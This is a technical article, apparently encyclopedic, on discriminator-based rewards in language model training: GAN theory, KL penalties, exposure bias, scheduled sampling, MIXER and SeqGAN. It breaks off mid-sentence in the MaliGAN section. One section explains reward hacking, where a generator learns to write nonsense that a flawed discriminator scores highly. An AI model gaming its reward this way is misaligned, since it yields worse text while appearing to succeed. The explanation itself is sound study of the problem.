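# Discriminator-based rewards in text generation and language model training

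## Text generators, likelihood training and the adversarial game

A discriminator-based reward is a score that one model, the discriminator, gives to text written by the model being trained, the generator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's text from reference text written by people, experts or a stronger model. It scores each generated text by how closely it resembles the reference text, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Some papers call the generator a policy or a student, and the discriminator a critic or a judge.

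The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced and tested on images. Researchers began applying it to text in 2016, found over the next few years that well-tuned conventional training did better, and returned to it in 2025 and 2026 for large language models. Its appeal is that nobody has to write down what makes a text good. It uses a collection of good examples instead, which is easier to come by. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives poems and chatbot replies as cases where no ready-made score exists.

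### Writing one token at a time

The generators in question are mostly autoregressive language models. Such a model writes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the text so far (the prefix), computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum. It samples one token, appends it to the prefix and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

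q(x) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model can therefore compute the exact probability it gives to any text. The image generators of the first GANs could not do this for images.

Temperature changes how tokens are sampled without changing the model's weights. The program divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, the model always picks its top token. Text sampled at a higher temperature is less repetitive but contains more mistakes.

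### What likelihood training optimizes

The standard way to train such a model is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the weights so that the model gives high probability to each next token of real text. For one reference text, the loss is the sum of −log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over its tokens. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) points out that a transformer, the network behind current language models, computes all these terms in a single pass over the text, which is a large part of why the method scales.

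Averaged over the reference distribution p, this loss differs only by a constant from the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the generator's distribution q lies from p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] = −Σ p(x) log q(x) + Σ p(x) log p(x)

The first term on the right is the likelihood loss. The second does not involve the generator, so minimizing the loss minimizes the divergence. Because the divergence averages over reference texts, it becomes very large when the generator gives almost no probability to something that people write. Probability given to bad text raises the divergence only indirectly, by leaving less for good text. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), averages over the generator's own texts, so it is large when the generator produces text that would be rare in the reference distribution, but it rises little when the generator leaves out some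 kinds of text.

The survey *Neural Text Generation* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) described likelihood training as imitation in which every reference token gets a reward of 1 and the generator's own output is never used. The model thus trains on real prefixes but must later continue its own. This mismatch, known as exposure bias, became the main argument for looking beyond likelihood.

### The adversarial game

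In a GAN the discriminator D takes a text x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is reference text. The two models play a game over one quantity:

V = E_p[log D(x)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x))]

Here E_p is an average over reference texts and E_q is an average over generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

For a fixed generator, calculus gives the best possible discriminator. Each text x contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and so

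D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

For an ideal discriminator D*, the odds D*/(1 − D*) equal the density ratio p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the text's probability under the reference distribution and q(x) is its probability under the generator. The log-odds are therefore log p(x) − log q(x), which is positive for texts the generator produces too rarely and negative for texts it produces too often. The discriminator's output depends only on this ratio and does not measure quality separately.

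In an example with only two texts, A and B, the reference distribution gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, while the generator starts at 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The first row of the table gives the ideal discriminator for the starting generator, and the other rows give it for generators that produce A more often.

| Generator's probability of A and B | D*(A) | D*(B) | Log-odds of A | Log-odds of B |
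|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.29 | +0.47 | −0.92 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.80 | −0.17 | +1.39 |

The pressure towards A weakens as the generator improves, vanishes when it matches the reference distribution, and reverses if it overshoots. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this match is the only solution of the game. Against an ideal discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generator's distribution and the reference, a symmetric measure of distance that is zero only when the two are identical. In the example, V starts at about −1.00 and has a minimum of about −1.39.

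Their proof that training reaches the solution assumes that the discriminator is optimal in every round, the generator's updates are sufficiently small, and the models are flexible enough to represent any distribution. With large updates, the generator can alternate between outputs without reaching the solution. Suppose it switched in each round to whatever the current discriminator scored highest. Starting from the first row, it would write only A. The next optimal discriminator would score A at 0.44 and B at 1, so the generator would switch to writing only B, then return to A in the following round.

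In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between training the two models, using one discriminator step per generator step in their experiments. They also changed the generator's objective from minimizing log(1 − D) to maximizing log D. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated samples with near certainty, so D is close to 0, where log(1 − D) is almost flat and gives the generator hardly any gradient. Maximizing log D has the same fixed point and gives a much stronger gradient when D is small.

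### Reward and policy in text terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Yu and colleagues described text generation in these terms. The state is the sequence of tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the generator's probability distribution over that token. The reward is the discriminator's score, given once the text is complete. Because tokens are discrete, a gradient cannot pass from the discriminator back through them as it can through the pixels of an image. Yu and colleagues instead used a policy gradient, which samples texts and raises the probability of those with higher rewards.

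The reward can be D, log D or the log-odds, and the choice affects what the generator learns. If the discriminator stays optimal as the generator changes, a policy gradient on the log-odds lowers the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over the generator's own texts, which is the reverse KL divergence. This kind of adversarial training therefore discourages implausible output more strongly than likelihood training does, but it is also more tolerant of gaps in coverage.

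If the discriminator from the first row of the table is frozen and D is used as the reward, the generator's expected reward is 0.8 · q(A) + 0.2 · q(B), which is largest when q(A) = 1. The generator does best by never writing B, even though B makes up one fifth of the reference distribution. Under any fixed reward with a single top-scoring text, the generator does best by writing only that text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, called this distribution collapse and stressed that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration prevents it, because the objective does not reward variety. Dai and Du similarly identified the lack of a term for variety in the original GAN objective as one source of mode collapse, the narrowing of a generator's output to a few kinds of text.

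### What a KL penalty changes

The usual remedy is to charge the generator for moving away from a fixed starting model π₀, normally the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward and β sets the price of departure. To find the best q, define a new distribution π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting π₀ out of the objective cancels the reward term and leaves β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = π*. The optimum is therefore the starting model reweighted by the exponentiated reward. It keeps every text that the starting model could write.

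In the two-text example, suppose the starting model is the generator, with probabilities of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the reward is the log-odds from the ideal discriminator, +1.39 for A and −1.39 for B. With β = 1, the weights are 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2, which is exactly the reference distribution. This holds in general because the exponentiated reward is p/π₀, so multiplying it by π₀ gives p. With β = 2, the stronger penalty keeps the generator at 0.5 and 0.5. With β = 0.5, the generator overshoots to 0.985 and 0.015, and as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to A. Using D itself as the reward with β = 1 would raise A only to 0.31. A frozen discriminator can therefore lead the generator to the reference distribution, but only if the discriminator is accurate, its score enters as log-odds and β has the right value.

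Training programs usually apply the penalty token by token. They estimate it at each token as β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, and add the reward at the end of the text (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook).

A small β can reduce the variety of a model's answers even when the reward is correct. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards from a verifier, a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All correct answers get the same reward, and as β shrinks the ideal optimum becomes the starting model restricted to correct answers, with its variety intact. Real networks cannot represent that optimum exactly, and a worse approximation can then score higher on the objective than a better one. In a toy case with five possible answers, three of them correct, one candidate was nearly identical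 to the ideal and was right 93% of the time. Another put 88% of its probability on a single answer and was right 98% of the time. For small enough β, the second scores higher. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty altogether.

### Imitating an expert and recovering a reward

Imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, also uses discriminators as rewards. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, in which a discriminator compares the learner's state–action pairs with the expert's, and the learner is rewarded for pairs that look like the expert's. In tests on nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance on the harder physics tasks. It does not recover a reusable reward, because once the learner matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator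 outputs ½ everywhere. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which builds the learner's own probability π into the discriminator, D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), and trains the learner on the log-odds, which equal f − log π. When the learner matches the expert, f still distinguishes between actions and, under suitable restrictions, can serve as a reward in new conditions. The two methods performed about equally on ordinary imitation. When Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, a policy copied over from GAIL scored −58.8, a new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130.3, and one trained on the true reward scored 315.5. AIRL needs the learner's probability for each action, which a language model computes for every token.

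### Reward exploitation

Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the reward through features that do not make the text better. It requires an error in the reward, unlike distribution collapse, which occurs even when the reward is correct. Discriminators are obviously prone to such errors on texts that neither the reference distribution nor the generator produces. The formula for D* does not define a score for these texts, and training includes no examples of them, so the network's scores for them are arbitrary. A generator trained to increase its reward may learn to produce the ones that score highly.

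The example can be extended with a third text, C, a piece of nonsense that the starting model writes once in 100,000 samples and to which a frozen discriminator mistakenly gives log-odds of +5. The optimal generator writes C about 0.15% of the time at β = 1, 6% at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 0.25. A KL penalty therefore limits how much the generator exploits the discriminator's error but does not correct it. Continued discriminator training can correct the error, because C begins to appear among the generated texts and its score falls, but the reward then changes as the generator learns.

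## Exposure bias: the case against likelihood training, 2015–2016

In likelihood training, a model learns to predict each token from a prefix of real text, a procedure known as teacher forcing. When it generates, it continues from prefixes it wrote itself. The argument against likelihood training combines this mismatch with two empirical claims, that a model predicts less well after a prefix unlike those in its training data and that its own mistakes create such prefixes. If both claims hold, one bad token makes another more likely, and a text gets worse as it gets longer.

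Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) made this argument in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* about recurrent networks, the standard text generators of the time. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a summary of it, the hidden state, from step to step. A few months later, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the mismatch "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

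### How fast errors could compound

Imitation learning already had a theory of this problem. Its simplest method, behavior cloning, trains a learner to predict the expert's action in each state that the expert visited. Likelihood training does the same, with prefixes as states and tokens as actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell showed that the learner's total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

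Suppose the learner departs from the expert with average probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The argument is short if the expert always acts the same way in the same state. The learner stays on the expert's path until its first mistake, so the probability that it makes any mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After that mistake, it may be in unfamiliar states and incur the maximum cost at every remaining step. At most T steps remain, so the expected extra cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

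*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the worst-case expected number of mistakes over T steps, with an error rate of ε, as Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1). With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this comes to 4.9 bad tokens out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200. If mistakes had no effect on later tokens, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

A learner's extra cost gets near the quadratic bound only if the learner cannot recover from its mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost of finishing the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant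 and the extra cost grows linearly with T. If a mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

The DAgger algorithm lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and adds the answers to the training data. But according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, no method that queries the expert can improve on behavior cloning in the worst case.

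This theory doesn't fit text well. Many next words are usually acceptable, so even a model with exactly the right probabilities would often choose a different token from the one in the reference text, and counting disagreements would overstate its errors. DAgger also requires correct continuations of the model's own mistakes, but a collection of texts contains only what people wrote after their own prefixes.

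### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues had no expert to supply targets, so they always used the next token of the reference text. For each token in training, the model received the true previous token with probability λ and otherwise one sampled from its own predictions. They started with λ at 1 and lowered it during training so that the model would gradually adapt to its own output.

They tried this on image captions, with two controls. One replaced the model's samples with random words, and the other never showed the model a true previous token. BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure how much a caption's word sequences overlap with those in captions people wrote.

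| Previous tokens during training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| True or sampled from the model (scheduled sampling) | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| True or random | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Always sampled from the model | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Random words alone produced about a fifth of the gain in BLEU-4 and more than half of the gain in CIDEr, so some of the benefit came from noise, which makes a network less dependent on any one input, rather than from practice with the model's own mistakes. Scheduled sampling also raised accuracy in parsing, where the network writes out a sentence's grammatical structure, from 86.5 to 88.1. A system that used it won the 2015 captioning challenge on MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned images.

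Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that the targets are flawed when the model's prefix no longer lines up with the reference text. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again, so the method teaches the model to repeat itself.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling is inconsistent, meaning that it can fail to recover the true distribution even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. This happens even with texts of two tokens, x₁ and x₂.

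When the coin keeps the true first token, the model learns the correct distribution of the second, p(x₂ | x₁). When the coin replaces the first token with a sample z from the model, the target is still the real second token, but the model cannot see the word that it really followed. Over many examples, the second tokens that appear after z have the overall distribution p(x₂), whatever z is. Leaving out constants, the objective is

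KL(p(x₁) ‖ q(x₁)) + λ · E_{z∼p}[KL(p(x₂ | z) ‖ q(x₂ | z))] + (1 − λ) · E_{z∼q}[KL(p(x₂) ‖ q(x₂ | z))]

The middle term is smallest when the model correctly uses the first token to predict the second, but the last term is smallest when the model ignores the first token. Unless the two tokens are independent, no model can minimize both terms, so the true distribution does not minimize the objective for any λ below 1.

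In a language with two equally common sentences, "thank you" and "good morning", a model that has learned the first words correctly will have the mixture λ · p(x₂ | x₁) + (1 − λ) · p(x₂) as its best prediction for the second. With λ at one half, it follows "thank" with "you" only 75% of the time, and a quarter of its sentences are "thank morning" or "good you". With λ at zero, that share rises to half. According to Huszár, the network then needs its hidden state only as a counter, because it learns which words are common at each position and nothing about the words before. This fits the very poor scores in the last row of the table, although Bengio and colleagues attributed those scores to the difficulty of learning from a model's early output. Huszár guessed that the winning captioning system had stopped training before it reached the faulty optimum.

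He also doubted that mismatched prefixes were the underlying fault. Because the forward KL divergence penalizes bad text only indirectly, a likelihood-trained model that cannot fit the data exactly will sometimes produce nonsense, whichever prefixes it trained on. Huszár proposed a weighted form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead:

π · KL(p ‖ m) + (1 − π) · KL(q ‖ m), where m = πp + (1 − π)q

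When π is one half, this is the divergence behind the original GAN. It behaves like the forward KL divergence when π is close to 0 and like the reverse KL divergence when π is close to 1. A version of adversarial training can approximately minimize it, which gave text GANs a justification that does not depend on exposure bias.

### Rewarding the whole text

Ranzato and colleagues replaced token-by-token targets with a reward for the whole text. In their algorithm, MIXER, the model writes a text, and the reward is that text's score on the metric later used to evaluate the model. The metric was BLEU for translations and captions, and ROUGE-2 for summaries. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference text's adjacent word pairs that also appear in the output. A policy gradient then makes the model's choices more probable if the reward is higher than a running prediction of it, and less probable otherwise.

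Policy gradient training never worked when started from an untrained network, because with a vocabulary of around 10,000 words, random output almost never earns a useful reward. MIXER therefore begins with ordinary likelihood training. It then applies the policy gradient to only the last two or three tokens of each text, and extends it backward in stages until it covers the whole text.

| Task and metric | Likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
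|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER changed both the training prefixes and the objective, so its gains don't show how much exposure bias had hurt performance. In translation, scheduled sampling achieved most of the same improvement while keeping the likelihood loss. In summarization, scheduled sampling made results worse, and MIXER's gain depended on the metric. A summarizer trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the likelihood model's 8.16, while one trained on BLEU scored 9.32. Training on one metric can evidently improve that metric while making the text worse by another reasonable metric. SeqGAN later kept the likelihood pretraining and the policy gradient but replaced the metric with a discriminator's score.

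### A discriminator on hidden states

*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) trained a discriminator on the hidden states of a recurrent network and, in some experiments, on its outputs too. The network ran in two modes, once on prefixes from the training data and once on prefixes it had generated, and the discriminator learned to tell the two modes apart. The network's loss was the usual likelihood loss plus a penalty whenever the discriminator correctly classified it as running on its own prefixes. Because hidden states are continuous, the gradient could pass from the discriminator into the network without a policy gradient.

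Lamb and colleagues used two accuracy thresholds to keep the two networks in balance. They let the discriminator's gradient reach the generator only while the discriminator's accuracy was above 75%, because a poor discriminator could mislead the generator. They stopped updating the discriminator when its accuracy rose above 99%. This upper limit was an early guard against discriminator dominance, in which the discriminator separates its two sources so well that its score no longer guides the generator.

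The benefits of Professor Forcing appeared on long sequences. Lamb and colleagues trained a handwriting generator on sequences of 50 pen movements and had it generate 1,000. Volunteers preferred the Professor Forcing sample to the teacher forcing one in 77% of 768 comparisons. Listeners rated its synthetic monastic chant at 2.20 out of 3, against 1.30 for teacher forcing. The gain in text was small. A character-level model improved from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character (lower is better) but took three times as long to train. The method made no difference on the same corpus split into words, or in speech synthesis with sequences under 100 steps. Lamb and colleagues suggested that long-range dependencies matter more when a model works with characters, but most of the text GANs that followed generated words.

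### Measuring the effect

These remedies assumed that exposure bias was large. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this by comparing what a model writes after real text with what it writes after its own. If a model's own prefixes make its output worse, real ones should improve it. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article. They then added 20 to 100 more tokens, either from the real article or from the model, and scored the next 20 tokens it wrote.

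Real prefixes improved automatic scores for quality and variety by about 1% at most, and the gap hardly changed with length. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters saw a difference of 0.02 to 0.04 in quality and 0.11 to 0.13, or about 3%, in consistency with the preceding text. The consistency gap did not grow with length either.

Scores such as BLEU are insensitive, since shuffling the words in real prefixes lowered them by only 6–10%. He and colleagues therefore built a second test in which they knew the true probabilities. They used one transformer in place of human writers and trained a smaller one on its samples. The smaller model's next-token distribution was at most about 3% further from the true one after its own prefixes than after real ones. Shuffled prefixes increased the distance by about 90%, so the test could detect damage. When the model continued from a shuffled prefix, the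 effect faded as it wrote further, whereas under the compounding argument it should have grown.

In an earlier draft, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He and colleagues also raised an objection in principle. A model that reached the minimum of the likelihood loss would match the reference distribution and continue its own prefixes perfectly, so exposure bias can arise only when learning is imperfect and the model overproduces the openings it continues worst. In their toy case, half the real texts begin with A and half with B, but the model begins 90% of its texts with A. Its next-token probabilities are off by 0.4 after A and exact after B, so its average error is 0.2 on real prefixes and 0.36 on its own. Likelihood training tends to avoid this, because the openings the model makes most probable are also the ones it has been trained on most.

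The draft also contained a test of ScratchGAN, a text GAN trained without any likelihood stage. ScratchGAN mostly did better after its own prefixes than after real ones, so it had no exposure bias in this sense. Its developers reported that its text was still worse than that of a likelihood-trained model.

He and colleagues studied open-ended writing and left open whether other tasks suffer more from exposure bias. Translation seems to suffer more, at least on unfamiliar material. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-to-English translation models on medical text and tested them on other kinds of text as well, including law, subtitles and the Koran. Human annotators counted hallucinations, meaning translations that were at least fairly fluent but unrelated to the source. In a typical case, a model translated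 the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it". The annotators found hallucinations in 1–2% of translations of medical text and 33–35% of translations of other text.

Wang and Sennrich then applied minimum risk training, a method related to MIXER that samples several translations of a sentence and shifts probability towards those with higher BLEU. In their better system, hallucinations outside the medical domain fell from 33% to 26%, while BLEU on medical text stayed at about 59. To find the mechanism, they compared the model's probabilities for correct translations and for unrelated sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar material, the likelihood-trained model gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so once the model had begun a wrong sentence, it had little tendency to return to the source,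 as the exposure bias argument describes. However, minimum risk training also changes the objective, so the seven-point drop can't be attributed to reduced exposure bias alone, and most of the hallucinations remained.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) tracked errors over longer texts. They gave the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it write up to a total of 512. This version had 117 million parameters. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia stood in for the human writer, and the error at each token was the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. They then compared the model's total error on its own prefixes with the total expected from its error rate on real prefixes. The excess was 39% with ordinary sampling and 25% at a temperature of 1.2. It was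 61% when the model always picked its top token, which also filled the text with repeated phrases. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, also examined the link between exposure bias and GPT-2's repetitive output.

Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts real text, barely reflected this excess. Its correlation with the error on real prefixes was 0.9997, but its correlation with the error on prefixes the model generated was only 0.40.

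Arora and colleagues describe the growth in total error as near-quadratic, but it stayed far below the theoretical ceiling of T²ε. At 512 tokens, that ceiling is 512 times the error without compounding, while the totals they found were between 1.2 and 1.7 times. The model they used in place of the human writer had also learned from real prefixes, so its probabilities after a garbled prefix may be unreliable. Their results differ from those of He and colleagues partly because they tested longer texts. If the excess error under ordinary sampling grows in proportion to length, 39% at 512 tokens corresponds to about 8% at 100, which is still more than He and colleagues found but broadly consistent with their result.

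### Training models on their own outputs

In 2025 and 2026, the argument serves mainly as a reason for on-policy training, in which a language model learns from text it generated. It applies most directly to reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and to small models that learn by imitating a larger one. A student model that trains only on its teacher's texts is like a behavior-cloning learner. But a teacher model, unlike a collection of human texts, can supply next-token probabilities after any prefix, including one that contains the student's mistakes, so developers can now run something close to DAgger. Developers who can obtain only the teacher's finished texts can instead use adversarial distillation, in which a discriminator scores what the student writes.

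The measurements by He and colleagues and by Arora and colleagues come from much smaller models and from texts of at most 512 tokens, so they give little idea of the effect's size in current systems. Longer outputs leave more room for errors to build up, but stronger models make fewer errors per token, and a model that has learned to check its work can correct an earlier step. Better results from on-policy training do not isolate the effect either, because the model usually also gets a new reward or new feedback from a teacher, as it did with MIXER.

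## SeqGAN and the problem of discrete tokens, 2016–2019

A GAN for images trains its generator by backpropagation, which works backward from the discriminator's score to calculate how each of the generator's weights affects it. If a slightly brighter pixel would raise the score, training adjusts the weights to brighten that pixel. In text, the calculation fails where the generator samples a token. The discriminator represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and backpropagation might show that moving the embedding of "dog" by 0.01 in some direction would raise the score. As Yu and colleagues observed, there is probably no word at that point, so the generator cannot make the change.

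Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, put the problem in a formula. Sampling from a softmax is equivalent to adding random noise gᵢ, drawn from a curve called the Gumbel distribution, to each logit hᵢ and choosing the token with the largest total:

token = argmaxᵢ (hᵢ + gᵢ)

If the totals are 2.0 for "dog" and 1.5 for "cat", raising the logit of "cat" by 0.1 leaves "dog" as the chosen word, while raising it by 0.6 changes the choice to "cat". The derivative is zero except at a tie, where it does not exist, so backpropagation gives the generator no useful gradient.

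Between 2016 and 2019, researchers tried two ways around the problem of discrete tokens. Most text GANs, including SeqGAN, treated the discriminator's score as a reward and estimated the gradient from samples. Others replaced the sampled token with a smooth mixture of tokens, which a gradient can pass through.

### SeqGAN step by step

A sampled text jumps when the weights change, but the average score over all possible texts changes smoothly, because each text's probability does. If q(x) is the generator's probability for a text and D(x) is its score, the average is J = Σ q(x) D(x). Since ∇q = q ∇log q, its gradient is

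∇J = Σ D(x) ∇q(x) = E_q[D(x) ∇log q(x)]

The right-hand side is an average over the generator's own texts, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The estimate uses the discriminator's score for each text but doesn't require differentiating the discriminator. This algorithm, the simplest form of policy gradient, is called REINFORCE.

Yu and colleagues built SeqGAN on it in five steps:

1. They train the generator by maximum likelihood on the reference texts. It is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.
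2. They have the generator write a set of texts and train the discriminator to tell them from the reference texts.
3. The generator writes new texts, the discriminator scores them, and a policy gradient updates the generator. The program does this a set number of times, called the g-steps.
4. The generator writes as many texts as there are reference texts, and the discriminator trains on both sets for k passes. The program repeats this with fresh generated texts for a set number of d-steps.
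5. Steps 3 and 4 alternate until the results stop improving.

The discriminator is a convolutional network, which applies many small pattern detectors to every window of neighboring words and keeps the strongest response of each. It can judge only finished texts. A single score for a whole text doesn't show which words earned it, so SeqGAN estimates a separate value for each token with Monte Carlo rollouts. After each token, the program makes N copies of the unfinished text, lets the generator complete each copy at random, and averages the discriminator's scores:

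Q(y₁…yₜ) = (1/N) · [D(completion 1) + … + D(completion N)]

For the last token, Q is simply the score of the finished text. The update then weights each token by its own value:

∇J ≈ Σₜ Q(y₁…yₜ) · ∇log q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the generator writes "she drank the piano" and the program runs three rollouts per token. The scores here are invented.

| Text so far | Scores of the completed texts | Value of the newest token |
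|---|---|---|
| she | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6 |
| she drank | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7 |
| she drank the | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6 |
| she drank the piano | 0.1 (finished) | 0.1 |

Without rollouts, all four tokens would have received a reward of 0.1. Rollouts give the first three words higher rewards than "piano", because those words could still have become a good sentence.

All four values are positive, however, so this update makes even "piano" slightly more likely. Only updates from other samples correct this. When the generator writes "water" after the same three words, the update raises the probability of "water" much more, and since the probabilities must sum to one, the probability of "piano" falls. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for a given discriminator, but it has high variance, so single estimates scatter widely around that average.

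A simple case shows how widely single-sample gradient estimates can vary. Suppose two words are equally likely and have values of 0.8 and 0.7. Sampling the first raises its logit by 0.40 (before scaling by the learning rate), and sampling the second lowers the first word's logit by 0.35. The true gradient is the average, +0.025, which is 15 times smaller than the typical error of a single sample. Reducing the error to the size of the gradient takes an average over about 225 samples.

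The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from each token's score. The baseline is an estimate of the expected score before the token was chosen. Subtracting it adds no bias, because the average of ∇log q over the generator's choices is always zero. With a baseline of 0.75, each sample in this case raises the first word's logit by 0.025. In the piano sentence, the prefix "she drank the" has a value of 0.6, so "piano" would get 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 and immediately become less likely. SeqGAN's published formula has no baseline.

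Rollouts also require a lot of computation. With 16 rollouts per token, a 20-token text requires the generator to produce 3,040 extra tokens and the discriminator to score 304 extra texts. The number of extra tokens grows with the square of the text's length.

### A random network as the true distribution

Nobody knows the true probability of a human sentence, so Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on an artificial language. They used an LSTM with random weights, which they called the oracle, to generate 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as reference texts. After training, each generator produced 100,000 sequences, and the oracle computed their probabilities. The score is the average negative log-probability, so lower is better. One rival method applied a policy gradient to the BLEU score rather than a discriminator's. The last row shows the score for the oracle's own sequences, which Guo,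 Lu and colleagues later reported in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (2017).

| Source of the sequences | Score |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.310 |
| Likelihood training | 9.038 |
| Scheduled sampling | 8.985 |
| Policy gradient on BLEU | 8.946 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 |
| The oracle itself | 5.750 |

SeqGAN had the best score of the trained generators, but it closed only about 9% of the gap between likelihood training and the oracle. The score also doesn't measure variety. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues reached a score of 5.50 just by sampling from a likelihood-trained model at a temperature of 0.4.

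SeqGAN's results depended heavily on how Yu and colleagues alternated training between the generator and the discriminator. When they updated the generator many times for each discriminator update, the score improved quickly but then became unstable, because the generator's texts had changed and the discriminator no longer scored them reliably. Training the discriminator for more passes reduced the instability. Learning became stable when they retrained the discriminator after every generator update. Giving the discriminator several fresh sets of generated texts in each round also improved the final score. These findings agree with GAN theory, which assumes that the discriminator is optimal in every round.

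A well-trained discriminator doesn't help if the generator is too weak, though. Likelihood training took about 150 passes over the data to converge. When Yu and colleagues stopped it after 20 and switched to adversarial training, the generator improved slowly and erratically. The discriminator rated nearly all of the generator's output as almost certainly fake, so almost every token received the same low reward.

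SeqGAN also did better than likelihood training on human-written text. Yu and colleagues trained generators on 16,394 classical Chinese quatrains and asked 70 experts to judge whether each of 60 poems was by a person or a machine. The experts attributed 42% of the likelihood model's poems to a person, 54% of SeqGAN's and 60% of the real ones. On paragraphs from Barack Obama's speeches, SeqGAN's BLEU-4 score was only slightly higher, at 0.427 compared with 0.416. The BLEU scores compared each generated text with the whole test set, so a generator could score well by repeating a few common phrases.

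### Weighting texts by the density ratio

Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that using D or log D as the reward sets the generator a target that moves whenever the discriminator changes. Their method, MaliGAN, weights each generated text by D/(1 − D) instead. For an ideal discriminator this is the density ratio p(x)/q(x), and the average update becomes

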